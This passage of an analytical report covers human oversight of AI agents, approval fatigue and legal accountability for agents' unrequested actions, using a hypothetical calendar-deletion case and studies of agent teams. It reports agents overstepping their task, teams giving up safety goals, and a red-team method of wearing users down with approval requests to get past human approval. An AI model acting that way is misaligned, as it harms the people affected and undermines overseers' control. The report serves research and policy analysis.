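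If an agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, confirmations can reduce mistakes by 90% only if users catch nearly every mistake they are asked to confirm. OpenAI's 90% figure refers to risk, which may not fall in proportion to the number of mistakes, but achieving that reduction still seems to require very attentive users.

### Approval fatigue

The main objection to approval rules is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

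Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to justify asking users for fewer approvals, but a refusal rate this low is still hard to dismiss.

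The $200,000 transfer is still worth reviewing at those rates. If the reviewer catches 17% of mistakes, the $5 review prevents an expected loss of $170, and at 5% it still prevents $50. But fatigue makes reviews of smaller actions hard to justify. With a 0.5% chance of error, a $5 review breaks even when the potential loss is about $5,900 if reviewers catch 17% of mistakes, and $20,000 if they catch 5%. Each trivial request takes time and also makes people less likely to notice a serious one.

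Attackers can also exploit fatigue. Microsoft's red team found that bypassing human approval was the failure it could exploit most consistently, and one of its methods was wearing users down with requests.

Approval requests can also fail because they contain too little information. An office manager who sees "Delete duplicate calendar?" has to trust the agent that it is a duplicate. Microsoft recommends writing the request from the tool call, not from the agent's description of it. "Delete calendar: Clients" would be better, but it still wouldn't include the cancellation emails, because the calendar service sends those. A useful request would include a warning that the deletion will email cancellations to 40 people outside the company and that nobody can recall those emails. The product would need to get that information from the calendar service.

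Chan and colleagues caution that people may ignore warnings that are too complicated, just as they rarely read terms of service.

### How developers supervise their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents run and talked most about reviewing the result.

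They had also developed shortcuts for reviewing:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the results for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because reading everything an agent produces would take too long. That is a reasonable view of coding, where people can usually discard bad work. One developer said that redirecting an agent that had gone off track didn't work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. That wouldn't undo 40 emails an agent had already sent. Another developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, which protects better against permanent mistakes because it works before the agent acts.

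The study covered only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most gave their agents fairly short tasks. The study shows how some skilled people supervise agents, but not how common each habit is. Office workers who know less about software may supervise agents less well.

### Replies to the objection

One response is to let software do most of the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that people had approved, while people refused only 6 that it would have allowed.

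The same pattern appeared in real use. Anthropic checked sessions that its safety systems had flagged for serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found them in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users mostly chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

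Another option is to ask for approval of the whole plan before the agent starts. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably concern design, not safety, but they suggest that people read plans. The calendar agent's plan would have helped only if it had listed the client calendar by name, and an agent can depart from a plan after the user approves it.

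Being able to interrupt an agent doesn't help when an irreversible action takes a single step. Some argue that users don't need to approve each step if they can intervene when it matters, and for long tasks the evidence is encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users let the company's coding agent run without approvals more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

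Companies can also check whether reviewers are still paying attention. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, including how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues raised the idea of a minimum review time, though a reviewer could wait that long without reading.

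The most direct remedy is to ask for approval only for actions that are hard to undo, which seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 250 tool calls would need approval about twice, few enough for a person to read each request properly.

The estimate has weaknesses. One of Anthropic's own models classified the calls, almost half of them were for software engineering, and the model judged each one in isolation. Judged that way, deleting a calendar that the company can restore for 30 days might well have counted as reversible, and the office manager would never have seen a request.

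## Who answers for an unrequested action

An office manager who was never asked to approve the calendar deletion had no chance to refuse it, so it would be harsh to blame the manager for it. The 40 clients may still want an explanation or compensation. The model developer can say that the product let the model delete calendars without asking, the product company can point to the model's mistake, and both can add that the manager's employer chose to use the agent.

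The frameworks classify missing accountability differently. Microsoft's taxonomy lists it alongside hallucinations and misread instructions, as one of the things that can go wrong with an agent. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI treat it as a gap in the rules that apply to every harm, and they want at least one human entity to answer for every uncompensated direct harm. Both views are reasonable, because people use "diffuse responsibility" for several situations, and a tester could find only some of them by examining a system.

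### Four situations with one name

- **Several parties could have acted.** Each of the three companies could have prevented the deletion, so each can blame the others.
- **No person made the decision.** Nobody at any of the companies chose to delete the client calendar.
- **No record shows what happened.** If the product kept no log, nobody could establish whether the agent opened the calendar before deleting it.
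- **Several agents each left the checking to another.** Suppose one agent lists duplicates and another deletes them. Neither checks whether a calendar is in use, because each treats that as the other's job.

The original calendar case involves several parties, only one agent, and no human decision. A record is missing only if the product's logs are poor.

| Situation | Closest framework | How the framework treats it |
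|---|---|---|
| Several parties could have acted | Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | Society should agree on each party's duties |
| No person made the decision | Chan and colleagues, 2023 | Humans stay responsible anyway |
| No record shows what happened | Microsoft's taxonomy, 2025 | A failure that developers can prevent |
| Agents left the checking to each other | No close match in Microsoft's taxonomy | Its multi-agent entries mostly concern attacks |

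DeepMind's structural risks sound similar to the situation with several parties but are nearly the opposite, because no single party could have prevented them.

A missing log belongs on a list of risks because only some systems have that fault. But an entry for harm that several parties could have prevented would apply to almost every incident, so it makes more sense to handle such harm through rules about who pays for it.

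### Microsoft's entry on accountability

Bryan and colleagues call their entry "insufficient transparency and accountability" and class it as an existing safety failure. It applies when people should be able to trace an agent's action or decision but can't because the system logged too little. In their scenario, an organisation uses an agentic system to help set annual rewards. Unhappy employees sue for discrimination, and the organisation can't explain the decisions because the system never recorded how it reached them.

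A tester can check for this fault before anyone sues by having the agent act and then trying to reconstruct the action from the log. The fault doesn't depend on whether the rewards were biased, so an organisation with a perfectly fair system would have just as much trouble proving that it was fair.

The name of Microsoft's entry is broader than its description, though. If the calendar product had kept a complete log, the entry would not apply, but the three companies could still argue for months about who should have prevented the deletion. A company that fixed its logging could find out what its agents did, but it might wrongly think it had also settled who answers for them.

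Bryan and colleagues recommend giving each agent a unique identifier, so that the audit trail shows which component did what. None of the categories that Microsoft added in 2026 concerns accountability, but the company now advises verifying agents' identities cryptographically instead of trusting the roles they claim. This advice is aimed at impostors, but it should also make logs more reliable by making it harder for one agent to act under another's name.

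Missing records seem to be a practical problem too. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, describes senior executives working through a simulated crisis at a mock company. The audit trails were too thin to reconstruct what an agent had done, supplier contracts didn't specify who answers for an agent's errors, and people had assumed that someone was responsible for oversight without assigning it. Vogel runs EqualAI, which held the exercise and published a governance roadmap shaped by it, so Vogel has a reason to emphasise the gaps. A simulation also can't show how common such gaps are.

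### Identifiers and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that holding the right people accountable requires knowing who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. It examines identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out.

An identifier shows people that they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. Unlike a watermark, which marks only the text, images or audio that a model produces, an identifier would also apply when an agent uses outside tools and services. If the cancellation emails had shown that an AI agent caused them, some of the 40 clients might have phoned to check before giving the time to someone else.

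The deployer is the obvious party to keep logs, because it runs the agent and can see the inputs and outputs by default. Logging is harder when people run agents themselves, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies supplying the computing power might help. It is also hard when an agent creates other agents to do part of its work, because the researchers know of no way to tell when this has happened. They don't recommend adopting any of the measures immediately, because all could reduce privacy or concentrate power.

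Someone also has to see the logs in time to act. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light. With that delay, the company in the calendar case would have missed its chance to restore the calendar by 40 days.

In their 2025 paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means confirming the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to licence plates, which connect cars to drivers. The identity doesn't have to be public, and a trusted intermediary could hold it until someone needed it for legal action. They suggest that each agent should have at least one human who can answer for what it does.

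Linking an AI agent to a person helps investigators find that person but doesn't establish who is responsible for harm the agent causes. Chan and colleagues accept this, and note that the employee using an agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation could all bear some responsibility. They also point out that today's logins usually identify only the user, and that no comparable system identifies other parties, such as an insurer that has agreed to cover part of the risk. If only the user's name is attached to an agent, people will probably blame the user first.

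### The nearest person and the rest of the chain

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over what happened. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

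One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misjudged what the aircraft was doing. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. Elish stresses that automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

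Approval requests could put an office manager in a similar position. If the manager had trusted the agent and approved the deletion, the record would show a human decision, and the companies could blame the manager. But an approval is weak evidence that the person could have known better. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a company that relies on approvals should expect its users to make such mistakes.

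*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines the companies further along the supply chain. Few organisations build an AI product from start to finish. Most buy models, data and computing from others, which may depend on further suppliers. Each participant can usually see only a step or two along this chain, and Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon.

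The office manager's employer knows the product company but may not know which model the product uses or whether the model changed last week. The product company can test the model but may not know how the developer trained it. The developer may not know that the product uses its model to tidy calendars. Even if all three companies are honest, they might disagree about who was at fault.

Cobbe and colleagues also emphasise that a few large providers supply many of the other companies and can largely dictate the terms. This makes it less likely that companies will negotiate a sensible division of responsibility. A small product company that wanted a developer to pay for mistakes made by the developer's model might have to accept a standard contract that rules this out.

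### What agency law offers

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others and do something nobody asked for. Agency law covers agents such as employees, brokers and estate agents, and the principals they act for. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt uses it to examine AI agents because they raise the same problems. An agent may know things the principal doesn't, has discretion over how to do the work, and may serve someone else's interests.

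Employer liability is an attractive model for unrequested actions partly because an employer can be liable for what an employee does carelessly on the job, even if nobody asked for that particular act. If a human assistant deleted the client calendar while tidying up, the employer could hardly avoid responsibility by showing that the manager had only mentioned meetings, because the assistant was doing assigned work badly. If the clients had a valid claim, the employer would have to answer to them for the assistant's carelessness.

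Courts can't simply apply this rule to software. An AI agent is not a legal entity, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, describes computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them. On that view, the clients might have to show that somebody chose, designed or used the calendar agent carelessly, which is harder than showing that an employee made a careless mistake at work.

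It is also unclear who the principal would be. The agent was working for the office manager, but the product company wrote its standing instructions and the model developer shaped its behavior. A supplier's update can also change that behavior overnight, which doesn't usually happen with a human assistant.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as bonuses, monitoring and penalties for disloyalty, will work well on AI agents. An AI agent has no career or savings to lose, it can act faster than people can monitor, and its decisions are hard to interpret. Outsiders also know little about how the leading companies design and test their systems. However, an investigator with access can inspect a model and its training data, which isn't possible with a human employee's brain.

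Kolt seems right to conclude that agency law helps identify the problems but that AI agents will need new technical and legal arrangements. The rule about employees suggests that whoever benefits from delegating work should be liable when it goes wrong, but someone would still have to decide which company that is.

### California's statute

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, which many people know by its bill number, AB 316, deals with harm that no person decided to cause. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and says it took effect on 1 January 2026.

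If the 40 clients sued in California, all three companies would fall within the statute, because one developed the model, another built a product on it and the employer used that product. None could argue in its defense that the agent had acted by itself. But the statute lets each present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the companies could keep blaming one another.

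The statute also removes a defence but does not create a new right to compensation. The clients would still need an ordinary claim, such as negligence or breach of contract. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so clients who lost only an afternoon might get nothing.

A company may not argue that the model acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. These arguments are similar in practice, so the boundary between forbidden and permitted arguments is uncertain. The argument that nobody could have foreseen the action should get harder to win as researchers publish more evidence that agents overstep, because a developer can know that a kind of mistake happens and still be surprised by a particular instance.

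Vogel mentions a proposal by US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would go further by extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. For the calendar deletion, the question would then be whether a company had been reckless in letting the agent delete calendars unasked, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

### Europe's new product liability rules

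The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), an introductory passage in the Directive confirms that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A company that sells an agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer.

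For the people it protects, the Directive largely solves the problem of having several potentially liable parties. The product company can be liable as the manufacturer, and the model developer can also be liable if its model was a defective component that made the product defective. The injured person can then claim the whole amount from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover some of it from the other. A company cannot reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that a third party contributed to the damage or by excluding liability in a contract. It may owe less if the injured person was partly at fault.

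But the Directive protects only natural persons, not companies, and only against certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The calendar case falls almost entirely outside this list. The client calendar was business data, and the company could restore it. The clients lost time and perhaps money, which the Directive covers only when the loss results from a listed kind of damage. A client might argue that the cancellation corrupted a private calendar by removing an appointment, but the claim would be small and doubtful.

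Purely financial losses from personal agents fall outside it too. Vogel describes an investor who asked the assistant Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their bank login details will bear the resulting losses.

The Directive would be much more useful to someone whose agent deleted the only copy of their family photographs while tidying a home computer. That person would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how it was presented, its foreseeable use and its effects in combination with other products. It is uncertain whether a single wrong deletion would be enough to show a defect, especially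 if the maker had warned users that the agent makes mistakes.

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it doesn't. This is of limited help when records are missing, because the duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose. The user might then rely on another rule, which lets a court presume a likely defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

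EU countries must adopt the rules by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products placed on the market from that date. An agent first sold in 2025 would normally stay under the 1985 directive. But companies keep changing the models inside their products, so courts may have to decide when an updated agent becomes a new product.

In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted three countries that had finished adopting the directive (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. On 1 December, Nicolas (2026) told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that from 9 December consumers would be able to claim for lost data. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. EU law generally doesn't let people sue a private company under a directive that their country hasn't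 adopted.

The national versions will also differ. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, note that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their proposals, which could make a defect easier to presume. Finland also plans to keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

| Question | California's statute | EU Directive |
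|---|---|---|
| Can a company blame the AI's autonomy? | No | Not a listed defence |
| Can a company blame the others? | Yes, as evidence of comparative fault | Not to reduce what it owes the injured person |
| Must the claimant show carelessness? | Depends on the claim | No, but must show a defect |
| Does it help the 40 clients? | A little, if they have another claim | Hardly at all |

The European Commission proposed separate rules for fault-based AI liability claims in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Such claims are closer to what the 40 clients would need. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn rules back, while centre-right members say the AI Act is enough. For now, the calendar case would probably depend on the contracts among the companies and with the clients,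 which the Directive leaves untouched.

### When agents leave the checking to each other

So far, the people and companies around a single agent have been the ones passing responsibility to others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do it too in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They ran the experiments with five Anthropic models, using the same model for every agent in a team.

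In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up one of the goals. The other main task was a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and still attract readers.

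Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents on both tasks. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On the recommender task, the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

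To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete system, whether any noticed harm, and whether any tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of the gap remained among runs that were alike in these respects. On the sepsis task, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the three behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the recommender task, the behaviours accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

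The 84% is strong but not conclusive evidence that the teams' failure to check their work mattered on that task. The researchers assigned agents to teams at random, but they could only observe whether the agents tested and fixed the software. Something else about a run might have caused both the better checking and the better result.

They also tried several remedies. The gains below show how many percentage points higher the safety score was than an ordinary team's, averaged across the five models.

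| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. Having coders review one another's work didn't reliably help. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help on the sepsis task either. The safety lead had the same responsibility but was the only one who held it, and could change any file to fix a problem.

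The coders had mostly failed by staying within their assigned tasks when they saw something going wrong, which is nearly the reverse of scope creep. A lead that can change anyone's files is better placed to prevent such failures, but it also has more opportunities to take unrequested actions. Srinivasan and colleagues recognise that initiative beyond an agent's assigned scope can itself be unsafe. They tested only Anthropic's models, and two of the four researchers work there, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with other companies' agents.

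### Agents from different organisations

A company can appoint a safety lead only for agents it controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents have:

- **Singular governance:** One organisation governs every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims.
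- **Federated governance:** Several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules.
- **Open environments:** Agents deal with one another over public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

For each risk they examine, Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act. The deploying organisation can do the most in the singular setting. In the other settings, it increasingly depends on shared agreements and public infrastructure, and no existing actor is in a position to address some of the risks. Their framework comes closest to treating diffuse responsibility as both a listed risk and a gap in the rules, because they start with a particular failure and then look for someone who could deal with it.

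The calendar case is outside their scope, since they study failures that arise between agents. But suppose the 40 clients also had agents, which read the cancellations and immediately gave the free time to other people. The office manager's employer could restore its own calendar but not the appointments, because it doesn't control the clients' agents. If everyone used the same booking platform, its rules could require agents to wait an hour before reusing a cancelled slot, but nobody could impose that rule on agents that only exchanged emails.

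### One responsible party or several

The best argument for making one party answer for the harm is that the injured person shouldn't have to understand the supply chain. The 40 clients know the company that cancelled their meetings, but probably not which model it uses. A party that knows it will pay also has a reason to add safeguards, buy insurance and keep good logs. Vogel wants companies to decide in advance who investigates an unauthorised action, who can halt the agent and how users get their money back. The sepsis experiment offers some support by analogy, since one agent with clear responsibility and authority did better than a team in which everyone was responsible.

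The analogy also shows the weakness of strict allocation. The safety lead could change any part of the system, but no company in the calendar case can. The product company can add a confirmation step, but it can't retrain the model. If it is always held responsible, the developer has less reason to improve the model and the user has less reason to give clear instructions. Shared duties give each of them a reason to prevent harm. They also reduce the risk that all the responsibility falls on whoever has the least power to refuse it, which is Elish's worry about the nearest person.

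These arguments mostly concern different stages, so a legal system can accept both. The injured person could claim full compensation from one obvious party, which could then recover a share from the others according to what each could have prevented. The Directive does roughly this for the damage it covers. In the calendar case, the employer would compensate the clients and then claim from the product company, which could claim from the model developer.

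That second stage depends on good records and on contracts that allow the claims, and large suppliers may write contracts that rule them out. The Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover its costs from a small or very small software supplier, which protects small companies that sell components. It doesn't similarly protect a small product company that buys its model from a large developer.
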